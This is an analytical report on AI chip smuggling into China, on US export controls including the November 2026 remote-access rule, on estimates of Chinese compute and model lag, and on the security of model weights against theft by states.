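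Chinese institutions therefore buy these chips openly, even when they are on the US Entity List. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes a purchase by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles and was blacklisted by Washington in 2001. Its management school bought two H200s from a little-known local company in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a CNN report that at least six blacklisted universities have reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. These purchases don't depend on the sales that Washington has allowed since January 2026. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* found that H200s were reaching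 Chinese buyers through the gray market before those sales began.

These universities behave like ordinary customers. Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 for each H200. It also paid 441,700 yuan for seven months' access to eight H200s, or about $1.50 per chip per hour. SemiAnalysis reported a higher hourly price, $2.35, for the less capable H100 in March. A ministry that ran a secret supply line would be very unlikely to leave a military university to buy two chips at retail. But a secret program would not publish its tenders, so procurement records cannot rule one out.

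Beijing's treatment of legal chips is further evidence that it isn't directing the smuggling. It has kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland, which would be odd if it were also working hard to smuggle in similar chips. Doing both could still make sense if Beijing wanted private companies to buy from Huawei while it quietly supplied its own laboratories with Nvidia chips.

American intelligence officials suspect a closer connection in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. According to *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), The New York Times reported in October 2026 that officials had concluded a top Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset who sent information to Beijing. On December 8 the newspaper reported that several current and former executives had kept in contact with China's Ministry of State Security and that officials suspected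 some of working for it. Shalev (2026), in *US Intelligence Finds More Spy Contacts at Nvidia's Buyer*, reports that the officials did not name any of them.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called Nvidia's ties with Megaspeed routine, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel told the House on December 2 that inspections had shown that Megaspeed was a real cloud business. The indictment that prosecutors announced on December 8 does not charge anyone with spying.

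Even if the suspicions are correct, they do not show that the ministry ordered or paid for chips. An intelligence service would want to hear from anyone with access to Nvidia's leadership, whatever that person's company did with its servers. The Soviet program's files recorded its requests, its budgets and the collectors it assigned, and nothing comparable has emerged from China.

### What forecasters expected

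In October 2023, before most of the known cases, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated how many chips smugglers could obtain in 2025 if they aimed for large quantities and had at least the tacit support of the Chinese state. It modeled shell companies that place small orders and real cloud companies that serve as fronts, the two pathways that CNAS later simulated for 2024.

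For the shell companies, Grunewald and Aird counted 21 Nvidia distributors in suitable countries, expected their number to grow by a factor of 1.7, and assumed that 60 percent of them would sell to a shell company at any given time. Each of those would supply three shell companies with 100 chips a year, and 2 percent of the chips would get lost on the way:

21 × 1.7 × 60% × 3 × 100 × 98% ≈ 6,300 chips.

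Their published median is only 1,500, and the listed assumptions do not explain the difference.

For the cloud companies, they assumed that two fronts each buy 8,000 chips a year, divert 80 percent and keep the rest to serve some customers:

2 × 8,000 × 80% × 98% ≈ 12,500 chips.

This is close to the published median of 14,000. An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that such a scheme could go unnoticed for years, partly because an inspector would find a working data center. A later simulation of diversion through overseas cloud companies produced a similar result.

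| | Median chips a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies, 2025 | 1,500 | 10–190,000 |
| Cloud fronts, 2025 | 14,000 | 900–210,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird's overall view, 2025 | 5,500 | 150–200,000 |
| Later simulation of cloud fronts | 18,000 | 1,600–200,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual smuggling, 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is about 50 times Grunewald and Aird's overall forecast and is above the top of every interval they gave. Their forecast also assumed a deliberate, state-backed effort, but most of the known smuggling looks commercial.

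Grunewald and Aird were right about the methods. They predicted shell companies and cloud fronts, which both appear in later investigations, and their list of likely transit countries included Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Taiwan. They underestimated the scale, partly because they expected each cloud front to buy only 8,000 chips a year and to avoid orders big enough to make the news. The $2.5 billion order in the Super Micro case would have bought about 74,000 chips.

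Demand also changed. Grunewald and Aird did not expect large-scale smuggling until Nvidia's next generation of chips, because China could still legally buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the banned models. The United States banned the A800 and H800 later in the month they published.

### How high is the ceiling?

The number of chips a state could obtain through cloud fronts depends on how many fronts it runs, how much each can buy, what share it diverts, and how much of the time it has a supplier:

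chips a year = fronts × order size × share diverted × share of time supplied.

Grunewald and Aird thought that more than about ten fronts would attract too much scrutiny if they behaved alike. The calculation below uses ten, each diverting 80 percent of what it buys.

As Nvidia's output grows, a buyer can order more chips without standing out. Grunewald and Aird expected Nvidia to make 5 million chips in 2025, so a front company that bought 8,000 would have taken 0.16 percent of them. Megaspeed imported roughly 240,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), about 1.2 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. No one has proven that any of these went to China, but one young company was able to buy that many. The same shares of the 23 million H100e that Nvidia will produce in 2026 would be 37,000 and 276,000.

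Every front company risks losing its supplier. If replacing a front takes a year, each position in the network is active two thirds of the time when fronts last two years, but only one third of the time when they last six months.

| Share of Nvidia's output each front buys | Fronts last two years | Fronts last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 200,000 H100e a year | 100,000 |
| 1.2% | 1.5 million | 740,000 |

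The upper row is too low to be the maximum, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e in 2025 without state backing. The highest figure, 1.5 million, is about three times that estimate and 6 percent of Nvidia's output. It could be too low, because the state might run more than ten front companies if they looked different from one another. It could also be too high, because ten companies the size of Megaspeed would be among the largest AI cloud operators in their countries, and Nvidia would want to know who their customers were.

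The number of chips a state buys matters more than the price of each. Unlike a broker, a state can run its front companies at a loss. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smuggling adds about 3 percent to the cost of a chip through cloud fronts and 25 percent through shell companies, far below the 50 to 100 percent markups on the black market. At the price Megaspeed paid, roughly $19,000 per H100e, 1.5 million H100e would cost $28 billion. At double that price, they would cost $56 billion, a large sum even for China, but 100,000 would cost no more than $4 billion.

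Transport is not much of an obstacle. Grunewald and Aird calculate that an Airbus A380 could carry, by weight, about 550 H100 servers, or 4,400 chips, so 100,000 H100s would need 23 flights. The state's control of its own border adds little, because Chinese customs officers already have no reason to stop the chips. Beijing has less to add than Moscow did, which gave its collectors much more help than private traders could get by themselves.

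Central control also makes a state's smuggling network easier to expose all at once than private smuggling. Unrelated brokers have to be caught separately, but when fronts share a paymaster, staff or software, discovering one can expose the rest. One KGB officer exposed the whole Soviet collection system. A Chinese official who did the same could cut the figures in the table to zero for a year or more.

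Alternatively, the state could set up front companies that it planned to use only once. Ten fronts could operate honestly until each had 50,000 H100s, then ship all 500,000 to China within a few weeks. Nvidia would never sell to them again, but the chips would already be in China. A private company would be reluctant to destroy a profitable business for a single shipment.

### More inspectors

Inspectors check whether chips are where the buyer promised to install them, but BIS has few people to do this. According to Grunewald and Aird, it had only one export control officer in Southeast Asia in 2023, based in Singapore. CNAS puts the agency's enforcement budget at $55 million. For fiscal year 2026 the White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget by 64 percent, to $313 million. Grunewald and Aird thought in 2023 that an extra $50 million would substantially reduce the chance of large-scale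 smuggling.

More staff would help most if BIS used them to check random samples. A customer with 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers, and one officer who spent five minutes on each would need 130 working days. A sample is much quicker. If the customer has diverted 80 percent of its chips and the officer asks to see five at random, the chance that all five are there is

0.2^5 = 0.03 percent.

Even if the customer has diverted only 3 percent of its chips, a sample of 100 would miss the diversion about 5 percent of the time. The difficulty is verifying that the chips are real. In the Super Micro case, inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers with swapped serial numbers.

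Money also cannot ensure that officials act on what they find. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, which had already begun in 2024.

### Do penalties outweigh the profits?

On paper, the penalties are severe. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and criminal convictions can bring up to 20 years in prison. The broker who bought servers for about $50 million and sold them for $103 million made roughly $53 million before expenses. A fine could reach $206 million, so the expected fine exceeds the profit if the chance of having to pay it is above

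53 ÷ 206 = 26 percent.

For the broker who made $50 million on a $230 million sale, the chance would only have to exceed 11 percent. Most smugglers face a much lower chance, because they live abroad and keep their money there.

CNAS recommends paying informants a share of the fines, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does at rates of 10 to 30 percent. CNAS estimates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. At the SEC's rates, an informant would receive $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million penalty. Senators introduced a bill for such a program in April 2025. A state can frighten its own agents into silence, but would find it harder to control the accountants, truck drivers and data center technicians that its front companies would have to hire abroad.

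Fines would not deter a government, which could treat them as a business expense or ignore them, but they could deter the companies it needs, such as a server maker that does most of its business in the United States.

### Prosecutions in transit countries

Police in Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan can arrest people whom American agents cannot reach. They usually need a violation of local law, and smugglers often commit one by lying about their goods or customers. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that, according to CNAS, were worth $390 million. Taiwan has indicted nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager.

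Grunewald and Aird expected the outcome of such cases to depend on the host country's relations with both Washington and Beijing. Those relations would matter more if the smuggler were a Chinese official. Singapore can try a local businessman without much diplomatic trouble, but arresting a Chinese intelligence officer would provoke a confrontation with its largest trading partner. An officer with diplomatic immunity could not be tried at all. China could also replace the local staff it lost, so prosecutions would slow its network more than deter it.

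### Can chips report where they are?

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip outside the United States. Grunewald and Aird proposed that exporters report every sale to BIS, which could then choose chips at random and ask their owners to show them. CNAS argues that BIS could require such reports under its existing powers. Without a registry, an inspector has to rely on the customer for a list of the chips that should be there.

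Location checks would replace the visit with a message. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there to a server in Singapore takes at least

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds.

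If a chip's answer reaches the server that queried it within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometers of that server. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the network may be congested, but an owner whose chip never answers quickly should have to explain why.

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, works only where customers and their governments accept it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips and require sellers to report suspected diversion. Baptista reports that members of both parties were still calling for chip-tracking requirements in November 2026.

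Commercial smugglers would struggle to defeat such checks, but a state has more options. Its engineers could try to extract the secret key from a chip and have another computer in Malaysia answer in its place. They would have to do this for every diverted chip, unless they found a flaw common to all of them. A state could also disconnect the chips, which would keep working even though the check would reveal that they were missing. To prevent disconnected chips from working, they would have to be designed to shut down unless they received regular permission to continue, and Nvidia has publicly rejected building in such a "kill switch."

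### The rule of November 19, 2026

The newest American measure covers both shipments and rentals. BIS published it as an interim final rule, which took effect at once, and is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, which is unusual.

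One part requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files reports. Goods already on their way had about a month to arrive.

Smugglers can respond to country restrictions by buying elsewhere, which is why Grunewald and Aird warned in 2023 that such restrictions would be only partly effective. Stanciuc reports in *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China's spy agency* (2026) that smugglers are already turning to Europe. The exemption for American companies leaves another gap, since they can smuggle too. A company in Houston has pleaded guilty to doing so.

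Another part deals with remote access. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. This applies to data centers anywhere in the world. With the H100's score of 15,832, the limit is

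12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is 95 servers, which draw about one megawatt. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years. With the newer B200, the limit is under 380 chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule deals with obvious ways around the limit. Data centers that share work as a single system count as one. An owner that bought chips for other customers needs a license before it uses them to serve Chinese companies above the limit. Data centers that were already above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk losing access to new chips. BIS will decide applications case by case, so it could still approve large rentals.

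A Chinese company can stay within the rule by renting up to 760 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. This could let it serve users but would not help it train a large model, which needs all its chips in close contact. Spreading out the million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent would take about 1,300 sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad, and that the firm counts $12.58 billion in cloud business that the rule has delayed or canceled.

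The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. The same chips can train a language model, and the owner of a data center cannot easily tell what a customer is using them for. ByteDance, one of the largest Chinese renters, could plausibly claim this exemption for much of its work.

Hidden ownership is a bigger problem. The rule applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control. An ordinary Chinese company would struggle to hide behind a foreign one for long because it has accounts, investors and employees, but an intelligence service could recruit a foreign businessman to own a front company on paper.

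The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made abroad. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest controls, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is in a country to which exports require a license. This might have helped expose the intermediary that ordered dies from TSMC for Huawei. Washington also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements. The governments of Malaysia or Thailand may fear these measures more than any penalty the United States could impose on a smuggler.

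### What money cannot buy

A state willing to pay any price could ignore fines and black-market markups. It could outbid private buyers for brokers' services and compensate the families of those who went to prison. But it could not buy another supplier equal to Nvidia, and only a few companies sell chips of this quality. The controls therefore work best where they make a seller's next delivery depend on proof that the chips it last delivered are still in place.

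If Nvidia delivered chips to new foreign customers in batches of 5,000 H100s and verified each batch before sending another, a front that diverted its first batch would never receive a second. Ten fronts a year would yield 50,000 H100s, and a state that wanted 1.5 million a year would need 300 new fronts annually. If customers also had to wait six months between batches, even a front that passed every check would need four and a half years to accumulate 50,000 chips. Genuine customers would face the same wait, and Nvidia could lose them to a competitor.

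This only works if the state cannot forge the proof. Random physical inspections would make forgery riskier, but only if the host country lets the inspectors in and they choose the chips themselves and see them run.

Limits on remote access have a similar advantage, because an operator can end a rental within minutes of discovering who the customer is. The state would keep whatever it had already computed, and it could rent through several front companies. But a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place for months, and a single discovery in that time could stop it.

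None of these measures would stop small purchases, and a state that needs only 500 H100s could even rent them abroad without reaching the 12 million TPP limit.

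## What can a state do with the compute it obtains?

China has enough compute to train a model as large as most of the models the American company Anthropic released in 2026, but far too little to match everything else American companies do with their chips. Chinese models trail American ones by several months.

### China's compute, added up

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to about 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). A year later the total is probably about 4.6 million.

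| Source | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent interval | End of 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 1.0 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 1.1 million |
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 0.5 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 million |
| China, total | 3.05 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 4.6 million |
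| United States | – | – | about 28 million |
| World | 20 million | – | at least 43 million |

The 2025 figure for smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI, and the 2025 figures for the other sources come from ChinaTalk. The interval for China's total also comes from ChinaTalk, which assumes somewhat less smuggling than Epoch AI does.

The 2026 total comes from an October study by the Institute for Progress, summarized in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, reports that the study attributes 24 percent of the total to rented chips and 22 percent to smuggled ones. Grunewald likewise estimated in November that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half. The table counts the roughly 40,000 H200s delivered in the past year with earlier licensed imports, and the remainder as Chinese chips.

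That remainder is the least certain entry. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e this year. Adding ChinaTalk's 904,000 brings the total to 1.8 million, which leaves 200,000 for other Chinese chipmakers. But Feith cites an earlier Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei would make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

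China's total compute grew by half in a year, but its share of the world's compute fell from 15 percent to at most 11 percent because Nvidia alone added about 23 million H100e. The American figure of 28 million H100e is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying China's 4.6 million by six. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts the compute installed in the United States at about six times what Chinese companies can use.

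For training alone, the Institute for Progress puts the American advantage at about 16 times. Both ratios can be right if Chinese companies use a smaller share of their chips for training. If American companies used 40 percent of theirs, for example, Chinese companies would have to use

40% × 6 ÷ 16 = 15 percent.

Before Washington restricted rentals in November, the Institute for Progress expected China's total compute to reach 8.8 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented. Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, combined with an end to H200 licenses, would raise the American compute advantage in 2027 from six times to twelve. By 2030 the advantage could be between five and seventeen times, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent from large American cloud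 providers, the advantage would fall to between three and five times.

### How many chips does one large training run need?

At 40 percent of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, an H100 completes in one day

0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or 32,000 H100s for 90 days. That is about 5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, and 1 percent of all the compute China had at the end of 2025. Even if smugglers brought in only 290,000 H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, they supplied enough for nine such runs at once.

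A run of this size is large even for the leading companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

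The calculation treats the smuggled chips as a single pool, but they belong to many owners, and most known black-market deals involved a few thousand chips at most. To complete the run in three months, a company has to gather 32,000 chips in one place. The largest schemes, such as the one prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, could supply that many. Tavenner compares the whole smuggled stock to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

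A state also needs to know how to use the chips well. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed the most to the recent growth in what models can do. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites an Epoch AI estimate that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the factor at about six. A laboratory with year-old methods would therefore need 96,000 to 192,000 H100s (15 to 29 percent of the smuggled chips) to match what a leading laboratory could do in 90 days with 32,000 (5 percent).

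### What do leading companies do with the rest of their chips?

Before the final training run, researchers test hundreds of ideas on smaller models and discard most of them. They also use existing models to write synthetic data, meaning practice text and problems for the new model. The new model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt is inference, so this stage needs chips that can generate text quickly. Running the finished model for users also requires chips.

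Leading companies do not publish a full breakdown of their compute. The best outside estimate is for OpenAI in 2024. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Final training runs for released models accounted for a minority of the $5 billion.

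The Chinese company DeepSeek provides another estimate. It reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, and CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company have 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Those chips provide 438 million chip-hours in a year, so the V3 run took

2.788 ÷ 438 = 0.6 percent

of a year's capacity. If DeepSeek had only 10,000 such chips, the share would still be just 3 percent. CSIS quotes the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who calls the final run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost."

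Inference can use more chips than training, and it continues for as long as the model is in use. A model that uses 50 billion of its weights for each token needs about 100 billion operations per token. Suppose the chips achieve 10 percent of their peak speed, since they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

| Users | Tokens per user per day | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people chatting | 20,000 | 23,000 |
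| 1 million programmers with AI agents | 20 million | 230,000 |

These numbers of users and tokens are invented, but they show why a company that has enough compute to train a model may not have enough to offer it widely. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Chinese users said DeepSeek had begun to cut off long conversations and cap daily use for people who do not pay. American companies also ration free use, so the caps alone are weak evidence of a national compute shortage.

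Many Chinese companies train their models abroad, where they can rent the best chips, and run them at home, according to people in the data center business quoted in 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. The November rule makes this harder. 정 reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, is having trouble developing its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release that month. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to compute abroad.

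Foreign companies can relieve part of the shortage by running Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American cloud company can download a model and offer it to its own customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread this way. The developer reaches these users without needing chips to serve them, although it may earn little or nothing from them.

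RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that export controls can affect a whole AI industry more easily than a single training run. A country with a sixth of America's compute can concentrate it on a few excellent models, but it will find it harder to support as many competing laboratories, experiments and users as America does.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

If compute were all that mattered, a sixteenfold disadvantage in training should produce a large gap. Most measurements put it at between three and eight months:

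- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found a lag of eight months.
- TIME cites an Epoch AI calculation that Chinese language models have trailed American ones by seven months on average.
- In October 2026 Epoch AI put models with downloadable weights six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.
- The Institute for Progress estimates 6.5 months.
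- The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed model on December 3, 2026.

These measurements generally compare when a Chinese model reached a given score with when an American model first did. The result depends on the test. Raschka used general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Epoch AI's October figure covers only cybersecurity, where Chinese developers may have put in less work. A developer can also train with well-known benchmarks in mind, which makes its model look closer to the leaders than it would on unfamiliar problems.

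The lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a Chinese company matches an American model seven months after that model's release, then publishes nothing for four months. The measured lag is seven months on the day of the Chinese release and eleven just before the next one. Raschka's figure is for a single day, so it can differ from a long-run average without either being wrong. It also compares Kimi only with closed models that the public can use, so it leaves out any stronger models that American companies have not released.

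A lag in months can be converted into a rough difference in compute. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4.6 times a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these raise a leading model's effective compute 13.8 times a year. The lags then correspond to:

| Lag | Effective compute of the leader relative to the follower |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 13.8^(3/12) = 1.9 times |
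| 7 months | 13.8^(7/12) = 4.6 times |
| 8 months | 13.8^(8/12) = 5.8 times |

By this calculation, Chinese models perform as if their developers had about a fifth of the leaders' effective compute, although China has only a sixteenth of America's compute for training. The calculation uses growth rates from early 2025 or before. If progress has since sped up, each month of lag represents a larger difference in effective compute. Even so, Chinese developers are evidently making up for part of their shortage in some other way.

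### How much of the gap is due to the controls?

One way to make up for a shortage of chips is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress considers it a key reason why Chinese models stay so close to American ones. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers lock in the gains from every generation of American models they distill. Beijing rejects the American accusation that Chinese companies do this aggressively and maliciously. Distillation still takes chips, but it saves the developer some of the experiments that the stronger model's makers ran to find out what works. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on it, the gap in capability understates how much the chip shortage would hold them back without it.

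China would have stayed behind even without export controls, because American companies had a head start and have more money. According to Brookings, another Washington think tank, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 36 times Alibaba's average of roughly $18 billion a year. Some of this difference may result from the controls, since a company has less reason to raise money for chips it cannot buy.

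A company can fall behind in AI for reasons other than a lack of compute. In Raschka's comparison, the best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leaders, twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon has no trouble buying Nvidia chips and makes its own AI chips. However, it may not have put its best work into a model it gives away.

The gap also does not show what stricter controls would achieve, because Chinese companies did much of their work on American chips that they smuggled, rented or bought under license. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese companies may fall as much as nine months behind now that Washington is restricting both chips and distillation. If the lag grows while both measures are in force, it will be hard to say which caused the increase.

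A lag of a few months would matter more if AI systems did much of the work of developing their successors. Compute would then limit both the number of automated researchers and the size of their experiments, and a country with six or twelve times as much compute could widen its lead. Rhodium Group describes this as the main disagreement in Washington. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls believe the United States has a short time to use its advantage, while Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang and his allies expect gradual development, in which Chinese dependence on American chips is worth more.

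### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's hardware has been mostly American, although it is often cited as proof that a company can do without restricted chips. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the United States restricted them. DeepSeek said it used H800s for V3, which it released in December 2024. Nvidia could legally sell H800s in China until October 2023. CSIS considers DeepSeek's claim believable because many of the company's innovations work around the H800's slow connections to other chips.

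The V3 run was also small. Its 2.788 million chip-hours come to 116,000 chip-days, or 4 percent of what a run of 10^26 FLOP requires. At $2 an hour, it cost $5.6 million, a figure that helped persuade many commentators that the controls had failed. SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times as much. It listed these chips:

| Chip | Number | H100e |
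|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,100 |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,600 |

If DeepSeek could use all of these chips together, it would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three and a half months. Nvidia could legally sell most of these models in China, but not the H100. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and CSIS notes that DeepSeek would have good reason to conceal any H100s it had.

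The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had then tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from the authorities. It reportedly could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. This fits the complaints about Huawei's software, because faults do more damage in training, where one can stop thousands of chips at once rather than interrupt a single answer to a user.

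In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training a new model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, says the smugglers reportedly bought the servers for phantom data centers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this. If the account is true and there were 5,000 chips, at 2.5 H100e each they would have increased the total in the table by almost half.

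Moonshot faces similar allegations. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said Moonshot had trained a model on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand and had distilled Anthropic's best model at large scale. Renting chips in Thailand was generally legal at the time. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. According to the documents, the distributor had bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

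If these reports are right, the controls did not stop either company from training a competitive model, but neither could rely on Chinese chips alone. DeepSeek did use limited hardware skillfully, and CSIS notes that other researchers have reproduced some of its results. But DeepSeek still seems to have wanted better chips badly enough to look for them abroad.

### Military uses

BIS justifies the controls mainly by the military uses of AI, yet many of these need only a few servers. One example is searching satellite images for ships. Suppose that a recognition program needs 3 trillion operations to examine one square kilometer. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 examines 133 square kilometers a second, and an eight-chip server about 1,070. The South China Sea covers some 3.5 million square kilometers, so one server could search all of it in

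3,500,000 ÷ 1,070 ≈ 3,300 seconds,

or 55 minutes. The state would need many satellites to take the pictures that quickly, but hardly any AI chips to examine them.

A drone that recognizes its target needs even less compute. It carries a small, cheap processor, much like the foreign parts in Russian missiles, and the military can train the recognition program beforehand on a few servers. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in half a year of Chinese procurement records, enough to fill seven servers with eight chips each. Chinese companies use hundreds of thousands of chips, but a research institute can do a lot with one server.

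Some military work is much larger. Suppose an intelligence service wanted a language model to read a billion intercepted messages a day, with 500 tokens in each. With the same model and assumptions as in the inference example above, it would need

10^9 × 500 × 10^11 ÷ (8.6 × 10^18) ≈ 5,800 H100s.

A model a tenth of the size would need 580. The larger number is too many to smuggle into a country unnoticed in a few crates, and it would take up most of the servers Russia obtained through India. For China, it is about 0.1 percent of the national total. Even if the controls cut that total by 90 percent, the government could give the military first claim on what remained, as the Soviet Union did with its computers.

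The controls can still affect the quality of the models a military uses. An army can adapt a published model on a few servers, but the best published models come from companies that need tens of thousands of chips to train them. A shortage that sets Moonshot or DeepSeek back by six months may therefore delay the military's next model by about as long, unless the military can get a better one elsewhere.

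## Can a state steal a model's weights instead of training one?

A leading intelligence service could probably steal the weights of one of the best AI models. Anthropic has acknowledged that no leading AI company, itself included, is secure against such an attacker. However, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has done so.

### A file instead of a shipment

A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, while the chips for a three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP fill 4,000 servers. Customs officers cannot stop a file sent across the border over a network, and the copy works as well as the original. The owner keeps the original, so a theft may go unnoticed, as SecurityWeek points out. For the same reason, weight theft cannot be estimated from missing goods, which is partly how Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling.

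In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND lists only two things that someone who has the weights still needs: enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

The size of the file gives defenders some help. Suppose a data center sends its users 100 billion tokens of text a day, at four bytes each, for a total of 400 gigabytes. If an alarm goes off when outgoing traffic exceeds the expected amount by 1 percent, a thief can take at most 4 gigabytes a day unnoticed. Copying two terabytes would take

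2,000 ÷ 4 = 500 days.

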